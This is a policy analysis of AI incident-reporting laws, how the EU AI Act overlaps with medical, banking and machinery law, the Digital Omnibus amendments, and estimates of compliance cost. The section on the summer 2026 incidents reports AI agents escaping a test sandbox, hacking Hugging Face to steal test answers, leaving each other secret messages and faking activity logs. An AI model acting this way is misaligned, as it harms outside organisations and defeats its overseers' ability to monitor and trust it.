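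Chatzitheodorou thinks this is a bigger practical risk than the short deadlines, because the first filing may become the official record against which authorities assess every later one. Lawyers will probably draft defensively and cut guesses from early reports, so a response team may lose the hunch that would have helped it most.

The laws ease this a little. NIS2 requires very little in the first 24 hours and provides that notifying does not in itself increase a company's liability. California and New York let developers file amended reports, and New York's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company can also protect itself by keeping one dated log of what it knew at each hour and copying every filing from it. This takes little effort and would help find the cause of the incident too.

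### What each authority does with a report

Cyber response teams use reports to stop attacks. Under NIS2, the team should respond to an early warning within 24 hours where possible, giving initial feedback and, if the company asks, technical advice. It can also warn other firms that run the same software. Reports under the Cyber Resilience Act are meant to get the flaw fixed for everyone who uses the product. Data protection authorities check whether the marketplace looked after the data and whether its customers know that their cards are at risk. They can order the marketplace to tell customers, and can fine it. A financial supervisor watches for trouble that could spread to other banks, and a device authority can make the maker correct or withdraw a product.

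Reports to the AI Office concern the model's behaviour. According to Kodama and Chen, the Code's signatories must explain, among other things, the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective measures taken or recommended. These explanations could show whether other customers' agents are likely to do the same thing, which none of the marketplace's reports would.

The American state offices have a smaller role. Both must review the reports and publish a yearly summary without names, California's starting in January 2027 and New York's in January 2028. New York's summary also covers recommended changes to the law. The reporting sections do not require either office to investigate or reply. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI warn that if reports sit in a state agency with limited authority,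 society bears the burden of reporting and gets little of the benefit.

The three state filings therefore serve one purpose, and one shared report could replace them with almost no loss. California and New York already allow something similar, since each may accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule. Dropping the GDPR notice on the grounds that the response team already knows about the intrusion would lose more, because that team has no duty to look after the 40,000 customers. The EU's proposed single-entry point would keep the different recipients and change only how reports reach them.

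### The incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, models from several developers entered real organisations' systems without permission, some of them during tests. The best-documented case involves OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model in a sealed environment with some safeguards off. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible. According to the broadcaster KQED, the victim again knew first, as Hugging Face had shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

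California had the only state frontier law in force, and it did not require a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena had reached a similar but more tentative conclusion in July. Nobody was injured, so only the deception category could apply, and they doubted that the hack showed materially greater catastrophic risk. They also noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

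In late August, after the hearing, the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had allowed to investigate, reported that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 700 agents had joined the attack. The findings make the deception much harder to dispute, but the emergency office has not publicly changed its view, and a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is a fair reading of the statute. It also supports Arnold and Llerena's main complaint, that a company must establish deception and increased risk before it has to file the report that would help officials judge both.

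In Europe, OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face hack but filed no formal report when its agents targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, or when they used a German-language website as a message board. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems. OpenAI says the agents used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm an attempt to exploit flaws there. The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but is vague about how serious an incident must be, and OpenAI seems to read the duty narrowly.

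Lawyers also dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. One likely reason is that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, and one of OpenAI's two models was unreleased. Maarten Herbosch and Hannes Bastians, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (2026), conclude that the Hugging Face hack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

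The AI Office has nonetheless started to use its powers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), drawing on a Euronews report, says that the office found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Anthropic's case concerned a model that had gained access to three outside organisations. There is no public record of whether Anthropic, or Meta, which disclosed a similar case, filed a serious-incident report, or whether any of the hacked organisations filed under the GDPR or NIS2.

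No authority has published an incident report or its own findings. Most public information comes from the companies and from investigators they invited, who accepted limits on their work. METR and Redwood agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. They covered only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. California's attorney general has opened an investigation that might go further.

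The gap has led some to change their positions. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new AI safety plans. Arnold and Llerena would make more incidents reportable but keep the first notice short, with a fuller account due once the company has the problem under control. That seems worthwhile, since the form has only four items. It would also spare companies much of the legal argument over whether an incident qualifies, which for rare events probably costs more than the filing.

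The emergency office's first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary will cover only critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed, so the Hugging Face hack may not appear.

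## General AI law on top of sector law

EU law already covered toys, lifts, aircraft and medical devices when legislators wrote the AI Act, so they had to decide which rules an AI component in such a product should follow. Annex I of the Act sorts the product laws into two lists. For products in Section A, which include toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices, the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, on top of the product law. For products in Section B, which include cars, trains and aircraft, the Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under the sector's own law. A company whose AI controls a lift's doors may therefore have to comply with two laws, while one whose AI controls a car's brakes has only the car law to comply with, which the Commission is supposed to update.

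AI in a Section A product counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component or is itself the product, and only if the product law requires a check by a notified body, the EU's term for an approved outside assessor. Several provisions of the Act are meant to spare makers of these products double work. Article 8 lets a maker build the Act's testing and reporting into its existing procedures. Article 11 requires a single set of technical documentation, Article 17 allows one quality management system for both laws, and Article 43 adds the Act's requirements to the conformity assessment required by the product law. These provisions combine documents and procedures but remove no requirements, so the single file must show compliance with both laws.

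### A scan-reading tool under both laws

The company that sells hospitals software for finding tumours in scans is a Section A case. *MDCG 2025-6* (MDCG, 2025) explains how the two laws combine. It is a non-binding set of questions and answers endorsed jointly by the Medical Device Coordination Group, which is made up of national regulators, and the AI Board, its counterpart for the AI Act.

The company starts by classifying its product. The Medical Device Regulation has four risk classes, and a notified body must check nearly everything above the lowest. If the tool falls into Class IIb, the second highest, it needs a notified body, which also makes it high-risk under the AI Act. The Act does not move it into a higher device class. A hospital that builds similar software for its own use needs no notified body, so its software is not high-risk by this route.

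The company also needs a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its product. The AI Act lists at least thirteen elements for such a system. The company already has many of them, such as procedures for risk management and performance testing, and can add the rest to the same manual. The device rules already require a continuous risk management process that looks for ways the software could injure a patient, and the Act adds bias and harm to fundamental rights to that process.

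The data requirements add more new work. The device rules concentrate on clinical data, which show how well the finished tool performs on patients. The Act also covers the data used to train and tune the model. If nearly all the training scans came from two hospitals with the same make of scanner, the company has to identify, document and address that weakness, even if the clinical study went well. The company must also design the tool to log its operation automatically throughout its lifetime and to allow a person to oversee it.

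Human oversight could have conflicted with patient safety. MDCG advises that a highly autonomous surgical robot should not allow a person to intervene at critical points if that would put the patient at risk. The manufacturer has to work out in its risk assessment when a surgeon may override the robot. The question is easier for the scan-reading tool, because a radiologist can disagree with it.

The laws also use different terms. The AI Act's "deployer" is the person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority, usually the hospital. The "user" in the device rules is the doctor or patient who handles the device. One set of instructions can serve both, but the company can't treat the terms as equivalent.

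One clinical study can be used under both laws, since a clinical investigation under the device rules counts as real-world testing under the Act. The company then sends one technical file to one notified body, which follows the procedure in the device rules. MDCG confirms that the usual sampling applies. For Class IIb, the notified body must read the file of at least one representative device in each group before it issues a certificate, so if the company sells three similar tools, the notified body may examine the training data of only one.

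The requirements that can be merged with sector law are mostly administrative, while the Act's additions are mostly substantive. The added work on training data probably matters most for safety, because a clinical study can miss a weakness that affects few of its patients.

### Too few assessors and too few standards

The EU was short of capacity to apply its medical device rules even before the AI Act added to them. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reports that a lack of notified bodies was an early concern and that 51 had been designated by October 2025. Legislators extended the transition to the new device rules until 2027 or 2028, depending on a device's risk class. The Council of the European Union's progress report *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) describes supply shortages and manufacturers withdrawing critical devices from the market.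 The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) also describes delays in patients' access to devices. This evidence suggests that rules written to protect patients sometimes harmed them by holding back useful products.

The AI Act will give the same assessors more to do. In the position paper *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, expects assessors to need GDPR-compliant access to manufacturers' data sets, and sometimes independent data for extra tests. The assessors also need approval under the AI Act. Under the July 2026 amendments, existing notified bodies may assess AI systems under their current approval if authorities have already checked their independence and competence, but they must apply for approval under the Act by 28 January 2028. The amendments' preamble describes this as an 18-month power. Read that way, the power ends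 six months before the duties for AI in products begin, and any authority slow to process applications will leave manufacturers with fewer assessors when they need more.

Some Section A laws let a manufacturer certify its own product if it follows harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it also follows standards, or specifications issued by the Commission, that cover all the AI Act's technical requirements. The only AI Act standard published by October 2026 covers quality management, which is a separate duty. If the others are not ready by August 2028, companies that used to certify their own products will have to use a notified body, which will lengthen the queue.

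### Banking: a smaller overlap than expected

The lending models that banking supervisors already examine are also high-risk under the AI Act. In November 2025 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates the EU's national banking supervisors, published a comparison of the AI Act with banking and payments law. The EBA found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines.

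This is partly because the AI Act already made allowances for banks. A bank that follows the governance rules in financial services law automatically meets most of the Act's duty to have a quality management system. It must still follow the Act's rules on risk management, monitoring after launch and reporting serious incidents. Banks can keep the Act's documentation and logs with the records they hold under financial law. Their usual financial supervisor normally enforces the Act.

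Even with "no significant contradictions", the two frameworks may still duplicate each other or diverge. Hogan Lovells warns in *AI regulation in financial services* that they do not integrate seamlessly and that a bank in good standing with its supervisor does not automatically comply with the Act. It also describes uncertainty over whether some statistical techniques count as AI, which pushes banks towards cautious assumptions. A bank with an old scoring model may therefore pay for compliance work that the Act does not require.

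The two sets of rules also protect different people. Suppose a scoring model predicts defaults accurately overall but wrongly rejects good applicants from one district. The bank loses a little business but stays solvent, so a supervisor concerned with its stability has little reason to object. The AI Act's rules on bias are meant to prevent this kind of harm to applicants. Treating compliance with banking law as full compliance with the AI Act would save work but leave those applicants less protected.

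### What the Digital Omnibus on AI changed

The Commission proposed the July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council adopted it on 29 June, and the amendments took effect on 27 July. A separate omnibus on data and incident reporting is still a proposal.

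The largest change is the delay of high-risk duties, by 16 months for uses such as hiring and by 12 months for AI in products. The Commission had wanted the duties to start once standards were available, with a final deadline, but according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but if the standards are late again, legislators will have to choose between another delay and enforcing rules that companies have no agreed way to meet.

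The table separates changes that remove duplicated work from those that postpone it or do something else.

| Change | Effect on the work | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Later start for high-risk duties | Postpones it | December 2027 and August 2028 |
| One application for assessors seeking approval under the AI Act and a product law | Removes duplication, if the product law offers a joint procedure | Now |
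| Cross-references between data protection and fundamental rights assessments | Removes duplicated writing | From December 2027 |
| Meeting the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity rules | Removes duplication, but the Cyber Resilience Act already provided for this | With the high-risk duties |
| Commission acts to limit AI Act duties that a product law already covers | May remove duplication | Commission must adopt them by August 2027 |
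| Machinery moved to Section B | Replaces two sets of AI duties with one | August 2028 |
| Narrower definition of a safety component | Removes the duties altogether for some products | August 2028 |
| AI Office as sole supervisor of some systems | Removes parallel supervision | Now |

Little duplicated work has disappeared so far, partly because most of the duties that would cause it have not begun. The Cyber Resilience Act provision does not help the scan-reading tool, because that law excludes medical devices. The planned Commission acts could help more, but the European Union's amending regulation allows the Commission to limit a duty only where the product law gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. For the tool, the duties most likely to be limited are risk management and quality management, where the device rules already require a similar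 process. The rules on training data and logs should remain, because device law has no close equivalent. The saving will probably be modest and mainly administrative.

Machinery was treated differently. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by the French workplace safety body EUROGIP, explains that the move takes machinery out of the AI Act's technical obligations. The Commission must add equivalent rules to the Machinery Regulation on technical requirements, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports, but the list includes no equivalent of the Act's duties on deployers. Under the Act, a factory using a high-risk robot would have had to assign competent staff to oversee it and suspend its use if it became dangerous. Workplace safety law covers some of these duties, but it was not written with AI in mind.

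The Omnibus also divided supervision more clearly. The AI Office, part of the Commission, now has sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. A developer that sells a chatbot based on its own model therefore answers to one supervisor instead of up to 27 national ones. If that developer also sold diagnostic software using the same model, national authorities would supervise the software, because they remain responsible for products under Annex I. They also remain responsible for AI in critical infrastructure, systems supplied by financial institutions, and AI for the police, border control and the courts. National authorities can ask the AI Office to look into a suspected breach, and the Office must tell them within four months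 whether it will act.

This arrangement should reduce contradictory decisions about the same chatbot, but it also makes enforcement depend heavily on the AI Office. The amendments require the office to have adequate resources, though only within the limits of the ordinary EU budget procedure.

### Did simplification weaken protection?

Digital-rights groups thought the EU's simplification drive went too far, and the delay is the easiest part of the Omnibus to criticise. Its effect is also lasting, because the Act's high-risk duties do not apply to a system if the same type and model was on the market before the start date, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030. If the scan-reading tool first goes on sale in July 2028, the company can keep selling it for years without meeting the new requirements.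 A 12-month delay therefore exempts products first sold during that year, some of them permanently.

The exemption could also discourage improvement. Retraining the model on better data might count as a significant change, which would bring in all the new duties at once, so a company with a tool that works reasonably well may decide not to update it.

According to the amending regulation's preamble, standards, guidance and national authorities were late, so keeping the original dates risked adding costs that outweighed the benefits. This is a good argument for products covered by product law. The scan-reading tool still needs clinical evidence and assessment by a notified body during the delay, so patients lose only the additional protection. The argument is weaker for hiring software, which no product law covers. Data protection and discrimination law still apply, but until December 2027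 the AI Act does not require the maker to check the software for bias before selling it.

Parliament and the Council also removed or softened some of the cuts the Commission had proposed. The Commission wanted to drop companies' duty to support AI literacy, but legislators kept a weaker version. They also restored the requirement that companies show it is strictly necessary to use sensitive data to find bias. Providers that judge their own system not to be high-risk, although it belongs to a listed category, still have to register it, but with less information than before. The Omnibus also added a ban to the Act, applying from 2 December 2026, on AI systems designed to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and on systems that foreseeably do so without adequate safeguards. The ban is unrelated to reducing overlap, so it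 is more useful to assess each provision of the Omnibus separately than to assess the Omnibus as a whole.

The sharpest disagreement, over medical devices, is unresolved. Parliament wanted to move every Section A law to Section B, but the Council's preference for parallel requirements prevailed, according to MedTech Europe, the device industry's association. The industry now looks to a separate revision of the device rules, which the Commission proposed in December 2025. In *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, Taylor Wessing also expects that revision to be the main forum for settling how the two laws fit together.

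Under that proposal, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains, AI medical devices would no longer have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements, though the Commission would keep the power to adopt specific rules later. The Commission must write replacement requirements for machinery by a fixed date, but it would not have to write any for medical devices, so the rules on training data could lapse without a substitute.

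In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, MedTech Europe responds to the charge of deregulation by arguing that patients need assurance that clinical AI meets robust requirements throughout its life, and that Parliament's approach would provide this. A single law could provide that assurance if it included the requirements on data, logs and oversight. If it left them out, the companies the association represents would save the cost of meeting those requirements as well as the cost of paperwork. One specialist told the news site Medical Device Network that the move was welcome but would probably bring a "disorderly transition" first.

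National governments are divided too. According to the Council of the European Union's progress report, several delegations support a single framework for AI devices, while some want to add to the Commission's proposed powers to set AI requirements for the sector. Several also saw regulatory gaps in the wider revision and were cautious about the cumulative effect of its simplifications. The Commission had not carried out an impact assessment because, it said, the key features of the existing law would stay the same. Parliament aims to vote in early 2027. Until then, the maker of the scan-reading tool has to prepare for duties that are due to start in August 2028 but that legislators may cancel first.

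### Sector regulators without a general AI law

The United States and Britain rely mainly on existing regulators. In 2023 the British government asked its regulators to apply five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, within their own fields, but gave them no new legal powers to do so. The scan-reading tool is a medical device in both countries, regulated by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency in Britain and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States. Neither country has a general AI law that also covers the tool.

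A single regulator can also adapt its procedures to AI. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device, so a company can retrain its model within the limits of the plan without a new application. The EU's AI Act also allows for changes that a provider has planned in advance, but in June 2025 the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group was still waiting for international guidance on such plans for medical devices.

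Northern Ireland is an exception to the British position. According to the UK government's memorandum on the EU amendments, the Machinery Regulation is among the EU laws listed in the Windsor Framework, the agreement on Northern Ireland's trade after Brexit. AI requirements that the Commission adds to that regulation should therefore apply to machinery sold in Northern Ireland, although Britain has no AI Act.

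Under the sector approach, protection depends on where each sector's law stops. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises doctors from the FDA's device rules, provided the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses scans remained covered. Hiring tools have no equivalent of the FDA. American and British discrimination law applies to them, but an applicant rejected by a biased tool has to suspect the bias before bringing a claim, and may never learn that an algorithm was involved.

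## How compliance cost accumulates and how it is measured

Governments usually estimate the cost of each rule separately, before they adopt it, but organisations pay to comply with all the rules together. Adding up the separate estimates therefore gives the wrong total, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Some of the best-known figures for AI regulation come from misusing such estimates.

### The Standard Cost Model

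The usual method is the Standard Cost Model, which began in the Netherlands and spread to almost all EU countries. In its simplest form:

cost per year = hours per filing × hourly wage × filings per year × number of firms

Analysts make the calculation for a "normally efficient business". They then subtract whatever firms would do anyway, which they call the business-as-usual factor.

California, New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to submit quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. If ten companies qualify, a summary takes 30 hours to write, filing it with each further state takes four hours, and an hour of staff time costs $150 including overheads, then complying with one state's rule would cost 30 hours × $150 × 4 quarters × 10 companies, or $180,000 a year. Filing with the other two states would add eight hours per company each quarter, or $48,000 a year. The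 total for all three states would be $228,000 a year, or $22,800 per company.

If each state ran the model separately, each would count the full 30 hours, and the three estimates would total $540,000. Summing official estimates overstates the cost of duplication because a company reuses its work. The business-as-usual factor matters even more, since a company that already writes such summaries for its board pays only for the filing, about $7,200 a year.

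### What the model leaves out

The model can include the hours a company spends learning a single rule, but it treats each rule separately, so it misses the work of comparing several laws and matching their different terms to the company's own procedures. That work costs a firm of ten people nearly as much as a firm of ten thousand. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, counts about 35 planned technical standards for the EU AI Act. It estimates that implementing one takes six to twelve months, and that following the standards will cost smaller companies roughly €200,000 a year or more.

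Paperwork estimates also leave out delay, even when they record the money spent. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O’Keefe and Frazier, 2026) gives an example from American environmental law, which requires federal agencies to study the effects of major projects before approving them. The average study cost between $250,000 and $2 million and took 1,675 days, or more than four and a half years.

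AI companies have already lost sales in this way. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that government action took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. A company with $5 billion in annual revenue that earned a fifth of it from the withdrawn models would lose about $49 million in sales over 18 days, roughly 2,000 times what it spends each year on the quarterly summaries. The government acted on security grounds, so merging reporting rules would not have prevented the loss. But if delay costs this much, a reform that only shortens forms would not reduce the largest cost.

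Some products never reach the market. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a working paper which found that the GDPR drove about a third of apps off Google's Play Store and cut the value users got from the app market by about a third. Any gain in privacy has to be set against that loss.

Costs can also rise faster than the number of rules. A company with *n* rules on one subject has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to check for differences, so four rules make six pairs and eight make 28. This is a worst case, because many pairs don't overlap and a well-organised company compares each rule with one master checklist, which takes only eight comparisons for eight rules. A small firm that looks up each new law as it arrives is less likely to have such a checklist.

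The Regulatory Review's *Considering Cumulative Regulatory Costs in Economic Analysis* explains another reason economists give. The Council of Economic Advisers under President Trump argued that a rule that raises regulatory costs by 10% raises the cumulative burden by more than 10%. Suppose an AI tool costs €100 a month to provide and sells for that price, and each €10 added to the price drives away 100 customers. A €10 fee drives away those who valued the tool at €100 to €110, for a loss of about €5 of value each. A second €10 fee drives away those who valued it at €110 to €120, for a loss of about €15 each, so it does three times as much damage as the first.

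The example works because a fee only moves money from one party to another, so the whole loss comes from the customers who leave. When a rule uses up staff time, most of its cost falls on the customers who stay, and each additional rule burdens fewer of them. The council's claim is therefore stronger for fees and for rules that restrict competition than for testing, which uses staff time.

### Three explanations of accumulation

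In 2013 Michael Mandel and Diana Carew of the Progressive Policy Institute, a centre-left American think tank, set out three ways the accumulation of rules could itself be costly. They argued in *Regulatory Improvement Commission* (2013) that no effective process existed for improving or removing old federal rules.

The simplest explanation is that many small obligations together block growth and innovation. A start-up selling hiring software might be able to afford each of a data protection assessment, a bias check, a registration and a set of user instructions, but together they might delay its launch until its money has run out.

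Overlapping, redundant or conflicting rules also interact to produce results that nobody planned. For example, a company might delete its chatbot's conversation logs quickly to limit its exposure under data protection law, and then be unable to give the AI regulator a reliable account of an incident the chatbot later causes.

The last explanation is that managers divert their own time and the company's resources from innovation to compliance. An article in Lawfare reports that some large firms may spend up to 40% of their cybersecurity budgets on submitting compliance reports, and that some bank security executives spend between 30% and more than 50% of their time on compliance. These are high-end figures, so a typical firm probably spends less. Showing that the diverted time makes anyone less safe would require separate evidence.

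Consolidating rules does not address all of these explanations equally. It should help most with interaction, since one text can use one set of definitions. It relieves the start-up only if the merged law demands less in total. It saves managers time only if they were doing the duplicated work themselves, and in a large company junior staff probably do most of it.

Mandel and Carew blame the cumulative burden on the way governments respond to events. After a scandal or an accident, legislators put new rules on top of the old ones, and the harm "actually compounds on itself", they write in a passage quoted by the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, also think the problem compounds, but their diagnosis is nearly the opposite. They compare it to the shortcuts in old software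 that make every new feature harder to build. In their view, this regulatory debt grows when Congress fails to pass laws suited to new technology and the government stretches laws written for other industries. On this account, a well-designed new law could lower the cumulative burden, and simply repealing old rules would not fix the problem.

### Measuring the whole rulebook

The best-known estimate of what accumulated rules cost is *The Cumulative Cost of Regulations* (Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto, 2020). It uses data on 22 American industries from 1977 to 2012, including how much federal regulation applied to each, to estimate how regulation changed companies' investment decisions. It then simulates an economy in which regulation stayed at its 1980 level. According to the Mercatus Center's *Regulatory Accumulation and Its Costs*, actual growth was 0.8 percentage points a year lower than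 in the simulation, which left the economy about $4 trillion smaller by 2012, a gap of roughly a quarter. The loss is so large because, in the model, rules discourage the investment that produces later growth, so each year's loss carries over into the next.

The result depends heavily on how the researchers measured regulation. Mercatus produces RegData, a database that counts restrictions in the text of federal regulations. By its count there are more than a million. Counting gives the same weight to a requirement to use a certain typeface on a label as to a requirement to install an emergency stop. It also does not show whether an extra rule added work or clarified an old one.

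The study also leaves out most of the benefits of regulation. If a rule prevents 100 deaths, national income barely reflects the gain, but it does reflect the cost of the equipment the rule requires. The Regulatory Review's *Improving How We Measure Cumulative Regulatory Impact* makes the same criticism of counting rules in general, and questions how anyone could tell whether 1,000 new rules in a year are too many or too few. Adding up official estimates of costs and benefits would be better, but many agencies estimate only costs, and some estimate neither.

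The study's funding is also a reason for caution. Mercatus, which generally favours less regulation, commissioned the original version. The Regulatory Review points out that most people who try to measure cumulative impact either hold that view or work for institutions that do. This does not refute the study, which later appeared in the academic journal *Review of Economic Dynamics*, but it does mean that too few researchers who would be pleased to find a small effect have studied the question.

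Some estimates are hard to believe regardless of who funded them. Mercatus also cites a 2013 study by John Dawson and John Seater, which implies that if regulation had stayed at its 1949 level, American output in 2011 would have been about $39 trillion higher, making the economy more than three times its actual size.

Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic estimated compliance costs more directly in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*. They combined records of the occupations in each workplace with descriptions of the tasks each involves to estimate the share of the wage bill spent on compliance. O'Keefe and Frazier quote their average of 1.34% of a firm's labour costs. The share was highest in workplaces with about 500 employees. Small workplaces are probably exempt from some rules, and large ones can spread the fixed costs over more people.

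A compliance cost of 1.34% of wages is compatible with a loss of a quarter of national output, because the wage figure covers only current compliance staff, while the output figure includes decades of forgone investment. The wage figure deserves more confidence because it rests mostly on data about existing jobs, whereas the output figure relies on a simulated economy. But the wage figure leaves out equipment, outside lawyers and delay.

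Neither study isolates overlap, but *Regulatory Fragmentation* (2025), by Joseph Kalmenovitz, Michelle Lowry and Ekaterina Volkova, does. It uses the text of the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules, to measure fragmentation, the extent to which several federal agencies regulate the same subjects. It then matches this measure to the subjects that affect each company. Companies facing more fragmentation had higher costs and lower productivity, profits and growth. Small firms were more likely to leave fragmented industries, and fewer new firms entered them.

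The researchers traced these effects to redundancy and, more strongly, to inconsistency between agencies. If the same holds for AI, agreeing on one definition of a reportable incident would save more than building one portal that accepts four definitions. This is an inference, because the study covers federal rules on all subjects, and AI rules come from different states and countries as well as different agencies.

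### Where the 17% came from

The most widely repeated figure for AI is that the EU AI Act adds 17% to the cost of a system. It comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), written for the European Commission, which used the Standard Cost Model before the law existed.

The researchers estimated the compliance cost for an AI system worth €170,000, a value based on price guides from software and marketing firms. They listed the tasks that five planned requirements would create, covering training data, record-keeping, information, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. These tasks would take 343 hours and cost €10,977 at €32 an hour. The researchers then added €12,800 for a fifth of a full-time post, €5,000 for security testing and €500 for extra data. The total was €29,277, or 17.2% of the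 system's value.

By this estimate, record-keeping and providing information took about 150 of the 343 hours and cost roughly €4,800, a sixth of the total cost. Most of the rest paid for work on data, testing and oversight. Merging documents could therefore remove only a small part of the 17%.

Several assumptions could make the 17% figure too low. Most experts at a workshop on the estimates said the assumed wage of €32 an hour was less than AI specialists earn. Doubling the wage, with everything else unchanged, would raise the figure to 31%. The researchers also compared a yearly cost with a one-off development cost, so a system that stays on sale for several years would cost more to keep compliant than the percentage suggests. The 17% also excludes the conformity assessment, which they estimated at €23,000 when an outside body checks only the AI system.

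They also estimated that combining that assessment with one the product already needs would reduce the cost to €16,800, because the company could share half of the documentation work and half of the testing time. The saving was only about 27%, because the assessor would still have to read the same AI documents and audit the same data.

Other assumptions make the 17% too high for most companies. It applies to a firm that does none of the required work already. After deducting work that firms already do, the researchers reduced the figure to 11% for 2025, assuming that this work could cover at most half of the cost. They also assumed that only 10% of AI systems would count as high-risk, so the other 90% would not incur these costs.

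Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, the think tank that later criticised New York's RAISE Act, turned the study into a much larger claim. Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, also said that a small or medium-sized business using a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. The study's own yearly figures show where the €31 billion probably came from:

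| Assumptions | Cost to the EU, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|
| Every AI system covered, no existing practice deducted, fast market growth | €31.3 billion |
| Every AI system covered, existing practice deducted, fast market growth | €24.2 billion |
| 10% of systems covered, existing practice deducted, fast market growth | €2.4 billion |
| 10% of systems covered, existing practice deducted, slow market growth | €1.0 billion |

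In September 2021 CEPS, the think tank that led the study, published a correction, *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*. It calls the €31 billion figure a gross exaggeration because the figure applied the 17% to every AI investment and ignored what companies already did. It also explains the €400,000. Setting up a completely new quality management system could cost between €193,000 and €330,000, and maintaining it about €71,400 a year. The upper setup estimate plus one year of maintenance is roughly €400,000, but only a company without such a system would pay this, and its second product would cost much less.

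In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Mueller reasonably responds that the debate depends on how many systems count as high-risk. Commission staff replied that including the cost of a quality management system would be "misleading", because most companies making AI systems already had one. That is probably true of medical device makers and less true of a start-up selling hiring software. But even if 35% of all systems were high-risk, the study's method would give about €8.5 billion over the five years. CEPS accepts that the true costs could be higher or lower than its estimates. Haataja and Bryson's *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* criticises both the Commission's analysis and the think tank's.

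People still use the figures despite the correction. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) repeats that compliance could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system, without stating the assumptions. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which argues for looser rules, puts the old total in its headline and says that a company with 50 workers could face initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE says that the Act could cost companies €3.3 billion a year, according to Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*. That equals the 2021 study's upper estimate for the whole world in 2025, assuming that the law covered 10% of AI systems. The study's corresponding estimate for the EU alone was €726 million. The match is suspicious, though the association may have reached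 its figure independently.

The 17% figure cannot be applied to frontier models either. The researchers assumed that compliance costs rise in proportion to a system's size, counting a €340,000 system as two units, so the share is the same at any size. On that assumption, a €100 million model would need €17 million of compliance work each year. In practice, reading a law or writing a safety framework does not cost hundreds of times more for a larger model. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) compares compliance costs with the total investment in building a model, which is a better approach for frontier models.

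### Large developers, small firms and contracts

The state frontier laws apply to very few companies, and complying with them costs little relative to those companies' revenue. Suppose a large developer employs 20 people only on state compliance, at $400,000 each, and pays $2 million for the Illinois audit. Both figures are deliberately high guesses. The total is $10 million a year, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company earning $5 billion and 2% for one just above the $500 million threshold.

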